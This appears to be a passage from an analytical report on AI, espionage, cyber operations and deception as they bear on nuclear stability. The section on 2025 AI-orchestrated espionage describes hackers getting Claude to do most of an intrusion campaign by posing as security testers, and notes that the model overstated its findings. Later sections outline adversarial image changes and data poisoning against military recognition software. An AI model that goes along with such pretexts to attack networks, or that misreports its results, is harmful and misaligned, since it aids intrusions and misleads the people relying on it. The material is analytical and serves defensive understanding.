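Fewer than 1 percent of the 1,009 people the tool flags are spies. The tool is still useful, because a flagged person is about 90 times as likely to be a spy as a randomly chosen employee. A flag is therefore a reason for investigators to look more closely at someone, but hardly any reason to suspend them.

For half of the flagged people to be spies, the tool could flag no more than about one innocent person in 11,000. Investigators might instead apply a second test with the same accuracy. If its errors were independent of the first tool's, it would leave about eight spies and ten innocent people flagged. In practice, the errors often have a common cause. An employee with a sick parent abroad may travel, borrow money and make late-night calls, and so fail several tests for the same reason.

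Repeated testing adds suspects. If the tool ran every month and its mistakes were independent each time, it would flag about 11 percent of innocent staff at least once in a year. In practice, its mistakes would repeat for the same people, so the share would be lower, but some employees would remain under suspicion indefinitely.

The US National Research Council made a similar calculation for lie detectors in 2003. It found that a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten spies in a group of 10,000 employees would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people.

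Laboratory results can hide this problem. Governments do not release records of real spies, so researchers often test insider-detection software on artificial data from Carnegie Mellon University. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 users are malicious insiders. On that data, about 87 percent of the flags raised by the tool in the example would be correct. Among the 100,000 cleared staff, less than 1 percent would be correct, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates, because malicious insiders are much rarer there.

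If an AI tool catches nine spies but misses one who works in a submarine headquarters, the missed spy may matter more than the other nine. If the tool flags nobody in a small unit, that is only modest evidence that the unit has no spies.

### Suspicion inside a nuclear force

A nuclear force can't treat every flagged employee as an ordinary administrative case, because leaving a possible spy at a launch console threatens the "never" requirement and suspending many innocent officers threatens the "always" requirement. Jamison describes a mild form of the second problem at US defense contractors, where unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs.

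In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, about half the total there, over cheating on proficiency tests. The others worked extra shifts, and the missiles stayed on alert. But this happened in peacetime, and the cheating was fairly easy to investigate. If the Air Force had suspected half the crews of spying during a crisis, it might not have known whom to use as replacements.

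Mass suspicion could also make staff less honest. Programs that screen nuclear personnel for reliability depend on people reporting their own and their colleagues' debts, drinking or depression. If these reports feed software that ends careers, people have a reason to keep quiet, and a foreign recruiter can exploit whatever they are hiding.

China has carried out the most extensive recent purge of a nuclear force. In July 2023 it replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, with officers from the navy and air force. The Communist Party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, in October 2025. It had already expelled two former defense ministers, one of whom had led the Rocket Force.

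The official charges mainly concern corruption. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported US intelligence findings that some Chinese missiles had been filled with water instead of fuel and that some silo lids did not work properly. Later that year the Pentagon's annual report on China's military said the investigations had probably led China to repair silos, which would have improved the force's readiness. Allegations of espionage come mainly from unofficial accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, had been accused of leaking nuclear weapons data to the United States, but Beijing has published no evidence of this.

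The purges show that Xi Jinping, China's leader, distrusted many of his commanders, but not that he doubts his launch orders would get through. No public evidence suggests that AI identified any of the purged officers. Commanders brought in from other services probably know less about missiles, and officers who fear investigation may avoid reporting bad news. Outsiders haven't been able to measure either effect.

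### How cameras and phones expose informants

Counterintelligence can also start with a known foreign intelligence officer and look for the people that officer meets. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) examined this danger to the FBI in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects*, a heavily redacted report released on June 26, 2025. The audit covers the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or places, and divides the data into five types: images from cameras, signals from phones and other devices, financial transactions, travel records and online activity.

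In 2018, a person connected to the drug cartel of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official who worked there. The hacker then used the official's phone number to obtain a record of calls and the phone's location. According to the FBI, the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people he met. The cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential informants and witnesses.

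The account does not mention AI, and a determined person could have done all of it by hand. AI would let an intelligence service do the same for everyone who leaves an embassy. In a 2022 memorandum reprinted in the audit, DOJ OIG warned that advances in data mining, facial recognition and hacking had made it easier than ever to identify FBI personnel and operations. Some FBI and CIA officials called the threat "existential."

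Suppose an intelligence officer meets the same informant in several unrelated places in a city with 10 million phones, and one phone in 1,000 is near each meeting by chance. About 10,000 phones would be near the first meeting. Only about 10 of those would also be near the second by chance, and the expected number near a third as well is 0.01. Three meetings could therefore be enough to identify the informant. The base rate is as low as in the search for spies among cleared staff, but each meeting rules out 99.9 percent of the remaining innocent phones.

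The calculation fails if the meetings are all near the same office, because hundreds of people will share the route. It also fails if the informant leaves the phone at home. But a phone that stays at home or goes silent only when a certain officer is out in the city can also reveal a pattern. Payments can identify people too. DOJ OIG cites a 2015 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which researchers could identify a cardholder 90 percent of the time from four transactions in anonymous data.

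The FBI's first response was weak. DOJ OIG asked for the FBI's analysis of its vulnerabilities and received one page of general points, although the FBI's counterintelligence staff had already produced a much more detailed study. The FBI introduced a mandatory 45-minute training course but could offer advanced courses to only a limited number of people. It told DOJ OIG it would take corrective action.

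Losing informants also makes satellite images harder to interpret. If a well-placed source is dead or too frightened to meet anyone, analysts must work out from the images alone why launchers have left their garrison.

### Could catching spies be dangerous?

A spy can reassure the government that employs him. If he works in an enemy headquarters and sees no preparations for an attack, his reports are evidence that none is coming. Arresting him cuts off that evidence, so a successful spy hunt could leave the government he worked for more frightened.

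Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is preparing to attack. The government's agent would report real preparations 80 percent of the time, and would wrongly report preparations 5 percent of the time if there were none. If the agent reports nothing unusual, the estimate falls to 5 percent. If the rival arrests the agent first, the estimate stays at 20 percent, and it may rise if the government sees the arrest as a preparation for war.

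In the 1980s the Soviet Union had unusually good sources inside the Western alliance. The East German Ministry of State Security's *US and NATO Military Planning on Mission of V Corps/US Army* (1982) summarizes parts of the secret defense plan of a US Army corps in West Germany. East German spies also obtained detailed technical information about the Pershing II missile. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported in 1983 that NATO was not preparing to attack. This would strongly support the argument, but it is his own account and presents him as having helped keep the peace.

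Soviet leaders remained afraid despite having these sources. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* concludes that US arms policies genuinely surprised and puzzled them, and that they came to think Washington meant to blackmail them or defeat them in a nuclear war. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how Soviet and East German intelligence worked together from 1981 to 1989 to detect signs of a Western first strike. A stolen war plan shows how an army would fight, but frightened leaders who read it can still believe that the army's government intends to start the war.

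A spy can also do serious harm to one country while reassuring the country he spies for. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cipher material to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. In a war, this could have cost American lives. Many accounts credit Walker with helping Moscow discover how easily the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines, which gave Moscow a reason to make them quieter. Quieter submarines weakened the US position but may have improved first-strike stability, because the Soviet Union became better able to retaliate.

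The argument for leaving spies in place is therefore too broad. Counterintelligence officers can't know which secrets an undiscovered spy will pass on, and a spy with access to nuclear command and control could help the enemy disable it. Still, a government that removes its enemy's sources during a crisis should expect the enemy to know less about its intentions, and may need to reassure the enemy in some other way. A government's own spies can also help by reporting what the enemy fears, as when Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, reported on Soviet fears.

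### Canopy Wing

East Germany's intelligence service might have reassured Moscow, but it also gave Moscow a reason to worry in the 1980s, when its agents learned of Canopy Wing, a US program to exploit weaknesses in Soviet military communications. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, described the program in a 2014 article. It targeted the high-frequency radio that the Soviet high command used to control its forces, including nuclear ones. The methods under study reportedly included jamming the links and inserting false messages. Accounts of the leak name two American servicemen who spied for East Germany, the Air Force linguist Jeffrey Carney and the Army signals intelligence specialist James Hall.

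According to Fischer, the program gave the East Germans "goose bumps." It is hard to tell how close it was to working, or what Soviet leaders thought of it, because much of the story depends on the recollections of former East German officers, whose service destroyed most of its files in 1990.

The reports would have given a Soviet leader who already feared a decapitation strike evidence that the United States was working on a way to carry one out. They cannot have caused that fear, since the joint search for signs of an attack began in 1981, before either man is known to have started spying. The reports also gave Soviet engineers a chance to fix the weakness. If US counterintelligence had caught the agents in time, Moscow would have felt safer, but its command system would have remained easier to disable.

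Canopy Wing shows that accurate reports from spies can alarm the government they work for rather than calm it. Whether such reports make nuclear war less likely depends largely on how quickly that government can repair the weakness they reveal. Until then, its leaders know that their orders might not get through and may feel pressure to send them early. No public evidence shows that Canopy Wing led to a Soviet alert or a crisis.

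### Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones that its agents had smuggled deep into Russia. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, had spent about 18 months preparing the operation, called Spiderweb. It hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins carried on trucks. Ukraine says the drivers didn't know what they were transporting. Near the air bases, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones took off. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

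President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones, each with its own operator. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and had been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

AI had a limited part in this. According to the SBU, operators controlled the drones remotely, and when some drones lost signal, AI took over and flew them along a planned route to the target. Other reports say that Ukraine used old Soviet aircraft in a museum to train software to recognize the bombers' weak points. That could have helped a drone with a poor connection hit a fuel tank instead of a wingtip. But the locations of the bases were known, and bombers parked in the open are easy to see in satellite images. There is no public evidence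 that AI planned the operation, recruited the agents or helped them avoid Russian counterintelligence.

Human agents used ordinary trucks to get the weapons close, which was the harder problem. Proximity matters for the mobile launchers discussed earlier because they can drive away during the 15 to 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive, whereas a drone released a few kilometers from a garrison would arrive within minutes. Small explosive charges can wreck a parked bomber and might damage a missile on its launcher, but they could not destroy a hardened silo or a submarine at sea.

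Russia kept those other forces, so the raid did not come close to removing its second-strike capability. It responded with conventional attacks on Ukraine, although its 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on critical facilities would disrupt its nuclear response. After the raid, Russian police began stopping and searching trucks. They faced the same base-rate problem as an agency looking for spies, since almost every truck would be carrying ordinary cargo.

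## Secret access to command networks

Canopy Wing would have interfered with Soviet command mainly from outside, by radio. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that hackers inside an enemy's computers could now do many of the same jobs more stealthily and precisely. They could read the messages on a command network, slow the network down, switch off parts of it or make it carry false information.

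Intruders who only spy on a command network leave it working, but they can learn which units are on alert, which links failed in the last exercise and whether a launch order is on its way. Intruders can also delay data, and the delay can look like an ordinary network fault. A US president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a missile warning, so a five-minute delay in the warning data would use up more than half of that time.

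Disabling a system is harder to hide, because operators notice a blank screen or a silent radio and start repairs. The attacker also can't count on the same method working again. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore doubt that anyone would seriously plan to disable a nuclear command network without also planning to destroy the nuclear forces while the network was down.

An intruder could use false data to hide a real attack, fake one or imitate an order. The leaked Canopy Wing documents reportedly described computer-simulated voices that would give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. A forged US launch order would need valid codes, so an intruder would probably find it easier to mislead decision-makers than to impersonate them.

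In 1979, a training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet attack at NORAD, which gives some idea of what false data can do. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that whatever has happened by mistake could, at least technically, be done on purpose. They add that a real attacker would need good intelligence and a way to stay hidden, and that NORAD caught its own mistakes.

### Why spying looks like preparation for attack

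Unlike a satellite that photographs a silo, software that an intruder uses to spy on a network can often also attack it. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that reconnaissance of a network uses the same methods of entry as sabotage, and that the software may later download a destructive component. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, began as reconnaissance.

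Suppose investigators find foreign code in a warning center, and the code has only copied files. The intruder might have wanted to check that its rival's nuclear weapons were under proper control, which would normally be reassuring. It might also have been preparing to blind the warning center on the first day of a war. The code may look the same in both cases, and the intruder would claim to be harmless either way. Lindsay, following the scholar Ben Buchanan, calls this the cybersecurity dilemma.

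The victim's reaction depends largely on when it finds the code. In peacetime it may treat the intrusion as ordinary espionage and remember it in the next crisis. During a crisis it is more likely to assume that the intruder is preparing an attack. Removing the code only partly solves the problem, because the victim can't prove that it has found all of it.

### What AI has changed

In mid-September 2025 the US company Anthropic detected hackers using its AI model, Claude, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. They got Claude to help by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms that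 were testing defenses.

Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and working out how to use it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. The group relied mostly on freely available tools. The group's main difficulty was that Claude's output overstated what it had found. It listed passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check the results.

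Models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. Attackers need to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner hasn't authorized. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and link those into a complete attack.

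*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines finding flaws and writing exploits separately. The group combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures exploit writing. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Organizations with access to the model reported far more flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may simply have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

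Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI reports that the model later also completed a simulated attack on industrial control equipment in three of ten attempts. The corporate network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of what it could do against well-defended systems. Still, these scores are a minimum for what AI can do now, since Anthropic's next model of this type, Mythos 5, was already modestly better in June.

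US Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* adds that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models, and that social media users then spread the quotation without its context. Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that a US official later explained that Mythos had found the flaws during a government test, not a break-in by an outsider.

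The government has not disclosed which systems it tested. Neither the 2025 campaign nor the public evidence on Mythos shows that anyone has used AI to get into a nuclear command network.

### Why nuclear networks are hard to attack

The 2025 hackers could reach their targets over the internet. To get into a closed nuclear command network, an intruder may need to tap a cable on the enemy's territory, get within range of a radio link, recruit an insider or tamper with a component. AI can help plan such an operation, but somebody still has to carry out the physical part.

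Much of the equipment is also old and unusual. Until 2019, one US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks. Few outsiders know how such machines work, and AI models were probably trained on little of their code. This obscurity gives some protection, but age also creates risks. Gartzke and Lindsay count antiquated equipment among the sources of vulnerability, and the head of US nuclear forces warned Congress in 2015 that the risk of failure was rising as parts of the system aged.

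Redundancy protects a command network just as having many mobile launchers protects a missile force. Suppose a launch order can travel by four routes, and an attacker has a 70 percent chance of blocking each. If the routes have nothing in common, the chance of blocking all four is about 24 percent. If all four depend on the same faulty chip, the chance could be as high as 70 percent. AI may weaken this protection by making it easier to develop a separate exploit for each route.

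The attacker also has to stay hidden for a long time. Lindsay expects an attack on a nuclear command network to need lengthy reconnaissance, specialized engineering and rehearsals. If the defender had a 2 percent chance of detecting the intrusion each month, it would have about a 52 percent chance of detecting it within three years. Faster AI reconnaissance would give the defender less time to detect the intrusion, but a model that tries thousands of things may set off more alarms.

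An attacker can't rehearse the whole attack on the real network without giving itself away, so it has to practice on a copy that may be inaccurate. AI could help build the copy from stolen documents, but it can't include a backup radio that the documents don't mention. The real network would also change during a war, as bombs destroyed parts of it and operators switched to procedures they had kept in reserve. A state that relied on the attack to prevent retaliation would find out whether it worked only when it was too late to turn back.

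These obstacles hinder an attacker who wants to disarm an enemy much more than one who only wants to spy. Even an intruder who could never stop a launch may leave enough evidence to make the victim doubt its whole command system.

### AI on the defender's side

Defenders have some advantages when they use the same models. They can give an AI their source code and design documents, which an attacker would have to steal, and they can test on the real equipment. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks used Anthropic and OpenAI models to find 75 flaws, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. Across 21 organizations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

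The modest result for curl may also be good news for defenders. If repeated searches of a well-maintained program find almost nothing, the program may have few flaws left that current AI can detect. Many programs in a command system are small enough to search this thoroughly.

A government that uses AI to search its own command system for flaws could spend months or years knowing about flaws it hasn't fixed. A company can often send out a fix within days, but the operators of a nuclear network have to make sure that the fix won't stop a valid order or let an invalid one through, and they may have to take equipment out of service to install it. Knowing about the unfixed flaws might make the government feel less safe than it did before the search, even though it would be safer.

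A stronger defense is to prove that a program can't fail in certain ways. Engineers write a precise specification, for example that one part of the system can never change another part's memory. They write a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks every step. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone tries, the proof covers every case within its assumptions.

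The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2015, engineers in a US military research program used it in the computer of an unmanned helicopter and gave hackers control of one part of that computer, but the hackers couldn't get from there to the flight controls. The proofs for seL4 took specialists years, which is why few organizations tried anything similar. AI models can now write much of such a proof. A model's mistakes along the way don't matter much, because the proof checker rejects any proof that doesn't work.

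Engineers might prove that a command system's software never accepts an order without a valid code, or that a fault in a display can't alter the underlying data. Such a proof would not cover a tampered chip, a bribed officer or a badly chosen specification, and the software would still pass on a false radar reading. But the proof would rule out whole classes of attack and give the system's owner a better reason for confidence than the absence of any known intrusion.

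Defenders also need reliable access to the models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expects advanced AI to speed up both attack and defense. Parts of the NSA had just lost access to Mythos 5, one of the models best suited to the work.

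### Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about secrecy

Gartzke and Lindsay begin by contrasting nuclear weapons with hacking. A country can show its rivals that it has nuclear missiles without making them much less dangerous, because even a single missile that gets through could destroy a city. This openness helps to keep the peace, because two sides that can see roughly how destructive a war would be are more likely to agree on who should back down.

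Access to a rival's network is useful only while the rival doesn't know about it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker who has secretly disabled part of a rival's command system therefore can't use that fact to threaten the rival. A vague threat would look like a bluff, and a detailed one would reveal what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

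In a crisis, the attacker then sees no need to back down, and neither does the target, because it still believes in a deterrent that may no longer work. Each expects the other to give way and accepts more risk than it would if both knew the truth.

Secret access to a command network could rule out a compromise. Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 100 points to each of them. Both believe that they have an even chance of winning a war and that each would lose 30 points from fighting. War is then worth 20 points to each (50 minus 30), so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 20. Now suppose that one side secretly gets into the other's command network, which raises its chance of winning to 95 percent and cuts its expected losses to 10. War is now worth 85 points to that side, so it will accept nothing less. The other side still thinks war is worth 20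 points to itself and will concede at most 80, so no deal satisfies both.

Gartzke and Lindsay set out how the result depends on what the target detects.

| What the target believes | If no one has broken in | If an intruder has access |
|---|---|---|
| Its network is secure | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because the two sides disagree about who would prevail |
| It has found an intrusion it can't remove | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike while it still can | The rival can briefly coerce the target, or the target may strike while it still can |
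| It has found and removed an intrusion | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

They think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is more likely to succeed in breaking in, and the weak one is less likely to notice. In a later paper, Lindsay lists 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation and rates this one the most dangerous, because it doesn't require anyone to panic or make a mistake.

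The argument requires the attacker to be extremely confident. The 30 points in the example are far too low for a nuclear war. If the attacker would lose 1,000 points from retaliation, even a 10 percent chance of it would mean an average loss of 100, the value of the whole prize. Because an attack is hard to test, a careful government would rarely be 90 percent sure that it had prevented retaliation, let alone 99 percent. The argument is more convincing for a leader who doesn't intend to fight but keeps escalating because secret access seems to make it safer.

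Nuclear forces are also less open than the argument suggests. Governments parade their missiles but hide their submarines and launchers, and Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this makes the balance harder to judge. They also accept that a government that suspects a break-in may become more cautious, but they still expect most governments to underestimate the problem.

AI may give more states the ability to break into a command network, which Gartzke and Lindsay thought only a few intelligence services had. It may also make secret access less durable, since a defender using AI to search its own code could fix the flaw an attacker was using without knowing about the attack. The attacker might then enter a crisis relying on access it had already lost.

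### Hubs, shared systems and trust in data

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that the effect of hacking a network depends on its shape. A network with a few large hubs and few links between them is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of the rest. A network with many small centers and many links keeps working after losing several centers, but it costs more and is harder to control.

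The other feature is entanglement, the term Schneider and others use when nuclear and conventional forces share networks. A satellite that watches for nuclear missiles may also track conventional ones in a regional war, and a radio link may carry orders to both kinds of forces. Schneider uses both features to predict where the danger lies.

| | A few large hubs | Many small centers |
|---|---|---|
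| **Shared with conventional forces** | Inadvertent escalation: an attack on conventional operations looks like the start of a nuclear one | Accidental use: the system is too complex for anyone to foresee every effect |
| **Nuclear only** | Deliberate escalation: an attacker knows what to hit and what it would gain | Hardest to disable, but least efficient and most expensive |

Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones makes an attacker less likely to hit a purely nuclear hub by mistake, but an attacker that hits one on purpose can be surer of the result.

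Entanglement could endanger the United States as well as its rivals. Schneider cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who argues that in a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack systems that the other used for both nuclear and conventional operations. As the war went on, either side could lose much of its nuclear warning and communications, even if its enemy did not intend it.

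AI encourages the use of central hubs for processing data. The United States once relied on a few satellites used almost only for warning. It now has many more sensors, and software such as NORAD's Pathfinder combines their data in large processing centers. Losing any one sensor now matters less, and the software may be able to fill the gap. But an intruder in a processing center could affect the data from all the sensors that feed it.

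Schneider considers command posts the most dangerous targets and also the hardest to reach. She thinks attacks on data are more likely, and they worry her more than an attempt to shut one down. An intruder could alter incoming reports or interfere with the software that interprets them, including by data poisoning. If operators don't fully understand how the software reaches its conclusions, finding one false report may lead them to distrust all the others.

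Suppose that during a crisis officers put the chance of an attack at 1 percent. Satellites and radar each detect 99 percent of real attacks and each give a false warning 0.1 percent of the time. If both report an attack and their errors are independent, the chance that it is real is about 99.99 percent. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an intruder in the processing center would make both show an attack when there was none. With the same two reports, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 50 percent. The sensors are as accurate as before, but the officers can no longer assume that their errors are independent.

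Officers in this position might wait for better evidence, which is safer if the warning is false but could be disastrous if it is real. A government that expects such doubts might prepare by raising alert levels or delegating launch authority. Schneider warns that a minor fault could then lead to accidental nuclear use. She also notes that wargames, including one with 580 players, suggest that a state with access to its enemy's nuclear systems can become overconfident.

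Schneider's predictions come mainly from network theory, because governments keep the layout of their command systems secret. The record is more reassuring, since people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms that might be false. But the best-known false alarms were accidents rather than deliberate deceptions.

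## Hiding forces and planting false evidence

Putting false data into a rival's command network requires breaking in, but a deceiver can avoid this by changing what the rival's sensors detect, so that the rival collects the false evidence itself. AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce. It also gives deceivers new targets, because software now does much of the searching.

Deception can interfere with each step of the intelligence process.

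| Method | Step it attacks | What the deceiver must know | How the target could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signals | Collection | The sensor's position, frequency and timing | Look from another angle, or vary the sensor's signal unpredictably |
| Altered appearance | Processing | Which sensor is watching and roughly how the software recognizes objects | Use another kind of sensor, separately trained software or a human analyst |
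| Data poisoning | Processing | Where the target gets its training data | Test the software on verified examples kept out of training |
| Fabricated media | Combination and assessment | What the real scene looks like and which sources the target trusts | Trace the source and compare it with the target's own images |

### False signals

Radar measures distance by timing an echo. A device that picks up the radar's pulse and sends it back one microsecond late makes an object seem 150 meters farther away. To put a false launcher into a radar satellite's image, the device would have to keep adjusting the delay and frequency as the satellite passed. An image from another angle or a lack of tire tracks might expose the trick.

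AI can help make the false signal realistic. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) describes training two programs together, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them, with each improving from the other's results. This technique produced early deepfakes, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also imitate the sensor signatures of important military targets. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) says AI can fake signals for other machines to detect, including radar, acoustic and thermal signatures. The deceiver needs good recordings of the real signatures, which a government can easily make from its own launchers and submarines.

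False signals fooled sensors long before AI. In June 1944 Allied bombers dropped strips of metal foil that looked to German radar like an invasion fleet approaching the wrong part of France. In 2017 satellite navigation receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport. There is no public case of AI-generated signals misleading a search for nuclear forces.

### Altered appearance

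Image-recognition software converts pixels into a score for each type of object. Someone with a copy of the software can calculate which small changes to the pixels would most lower the score for "launcher". These changes can make the software misidentify the launcher even when a person would barely notice them. The same changes often work against other programs trained on similar data, so the deceiver may not need an exact copy.

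Doing this to a real vehicle is harder. A launcher 20 meters long and 3 meters wide covers only about 670 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimeter resolution, so fine painted detail disappears. The pattern also has to work from several angles, in changing light and under a layer of mud.

The best public evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Chinese exercises. Defense One (2025) reports that China's military is teaching troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. The troops also practice noticing when their own machines are wrong. According to Defcros News' *China's War Planners View AI as a New Tool for Deception*, one side in an exercise lost more than half its units after being misdirected by decoy artillery and other tricks. Both sides were Chinese forces, so the result is weak evidence of how these methods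 would work against American intelligence.

### Data poisoning

A deceiver can poison training data without breaking into anything. A government that knows satellites are photographing its garrisons could paint the same mark on every launcher for years, then remove it in a crisis. If a rival's software had learned to identify launchers by that mark, it would miss them when the rival most needed to find them.

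C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, proposes continually polluting the data that China collects. It half-jokingly suggests naming a new US fighter jet "Stormy Daniels," after the adult film actress, so that Chinese soldiers searching for it would have to sort through masses of irrelevant pictures. It also warns that systems cut off from the internet can still take in bad data when they are updated from online sources.

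The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes China and Russia as developing defenses, such as validated data sets and software that looks for anomalies. These defenses need examples that the user already trusts, and a government may have very few verified images of a rival's launchers in hiding. Nobody has published a case in which data poisoning misled a military intelligence system.

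### Fabricated media

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that AI-generated pictures of military vehicles typically contain mistakes, such as the wrong number of axles. Tools that follow the outlines in a real image make fewer of these mistakes. The paper discusses a scenario in which someone fakes pictures of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. It says AI-generated satellite images could soon be useful for military deception.

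A fake picture is much cheaper than a dummy vehicle, but satellites won't photograph it, so the deceiver has to get it to analysts some other way, perhaps through social media, a commercial supplier or a supposed leak. A country that depends on purchased images is easier to fool than one that can check the site shown with its own spy satellites.

### The India-Pakistan fighting of 2025

During four days of fighting in May 2025, a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025) found that the voice was AI-generated and didn't match the lip movements (*Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). NewsMeter's *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* traced the footage to an old press conference. Five of seven audio detectors rated the voice as synthetic with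 high confidence, so an analyst who relied on one of the other two might have missed the fake. Several Indian news outlets reported the admission as fact and later deleted their stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*.

Much of the false material didn't require AI. Full Fact's *India-Pakistan misinformation circulates online following air strikes* found old footage from the Middle East presented as Indian strikes on Pakistan. Some people spread such material without caring whether it was true. Global Voices' *Guns, gags, and trolls* (2025) quotes a post in which the Indian channel The Jaipur Dialogues urged followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false." The channel also shared the Chaudhry deepfake.

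Officials spread false claims too. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), an Indian account, says Pakistan's state news agency falsely reported that India had fired six ballistic missiles and that most had landed in the Indian city of Amritsar. Chaudhry repeated on national television the claim that missiles had hit Indian territory. Politicians from India's ruling party reposted some of the false material, according to *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war*. They may have believed these stories or simply found them useful.

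No public evidence shows that a fabrication changed a military order on either side. The missile story was potentially more dangerous than the fake admission, because a missile could cross the border within minutes and leave little time to check a report of a launch.

The fakes continued after the fighting stopped. The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025) reports that an August 2025 deepfake showed India's air chief admitting the loss of six jets and a drone, and that the Indian government's press office publicly denied it. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* says the outlet has published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media since the conflict and that senior Indian officers were regular targets.

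### The Iran war of 2026

Some fakes in the Iran war concerned missile-warning equipment. The Tehran Times, an Iranian state-linked newspaper, posted satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW found that the post had over 950,000 views and that the site was actually a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025. Channels TV reported that a row of cars was parked in the same positions in the genuine image and the fake. Google's detection tool found a watermark showing that Google's AI had generated at least part of the "after" image.

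Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*, exposed a separate fake picture of a large US early-warning radar in ruins. The radar in the picture looked nothing like the real one. US commanders could find out the state of their own radar without social media, but another government would have had to check by satellite and might briefly have believed that the United States had lost part of its missile warning. There is no public sign that any government believed this.

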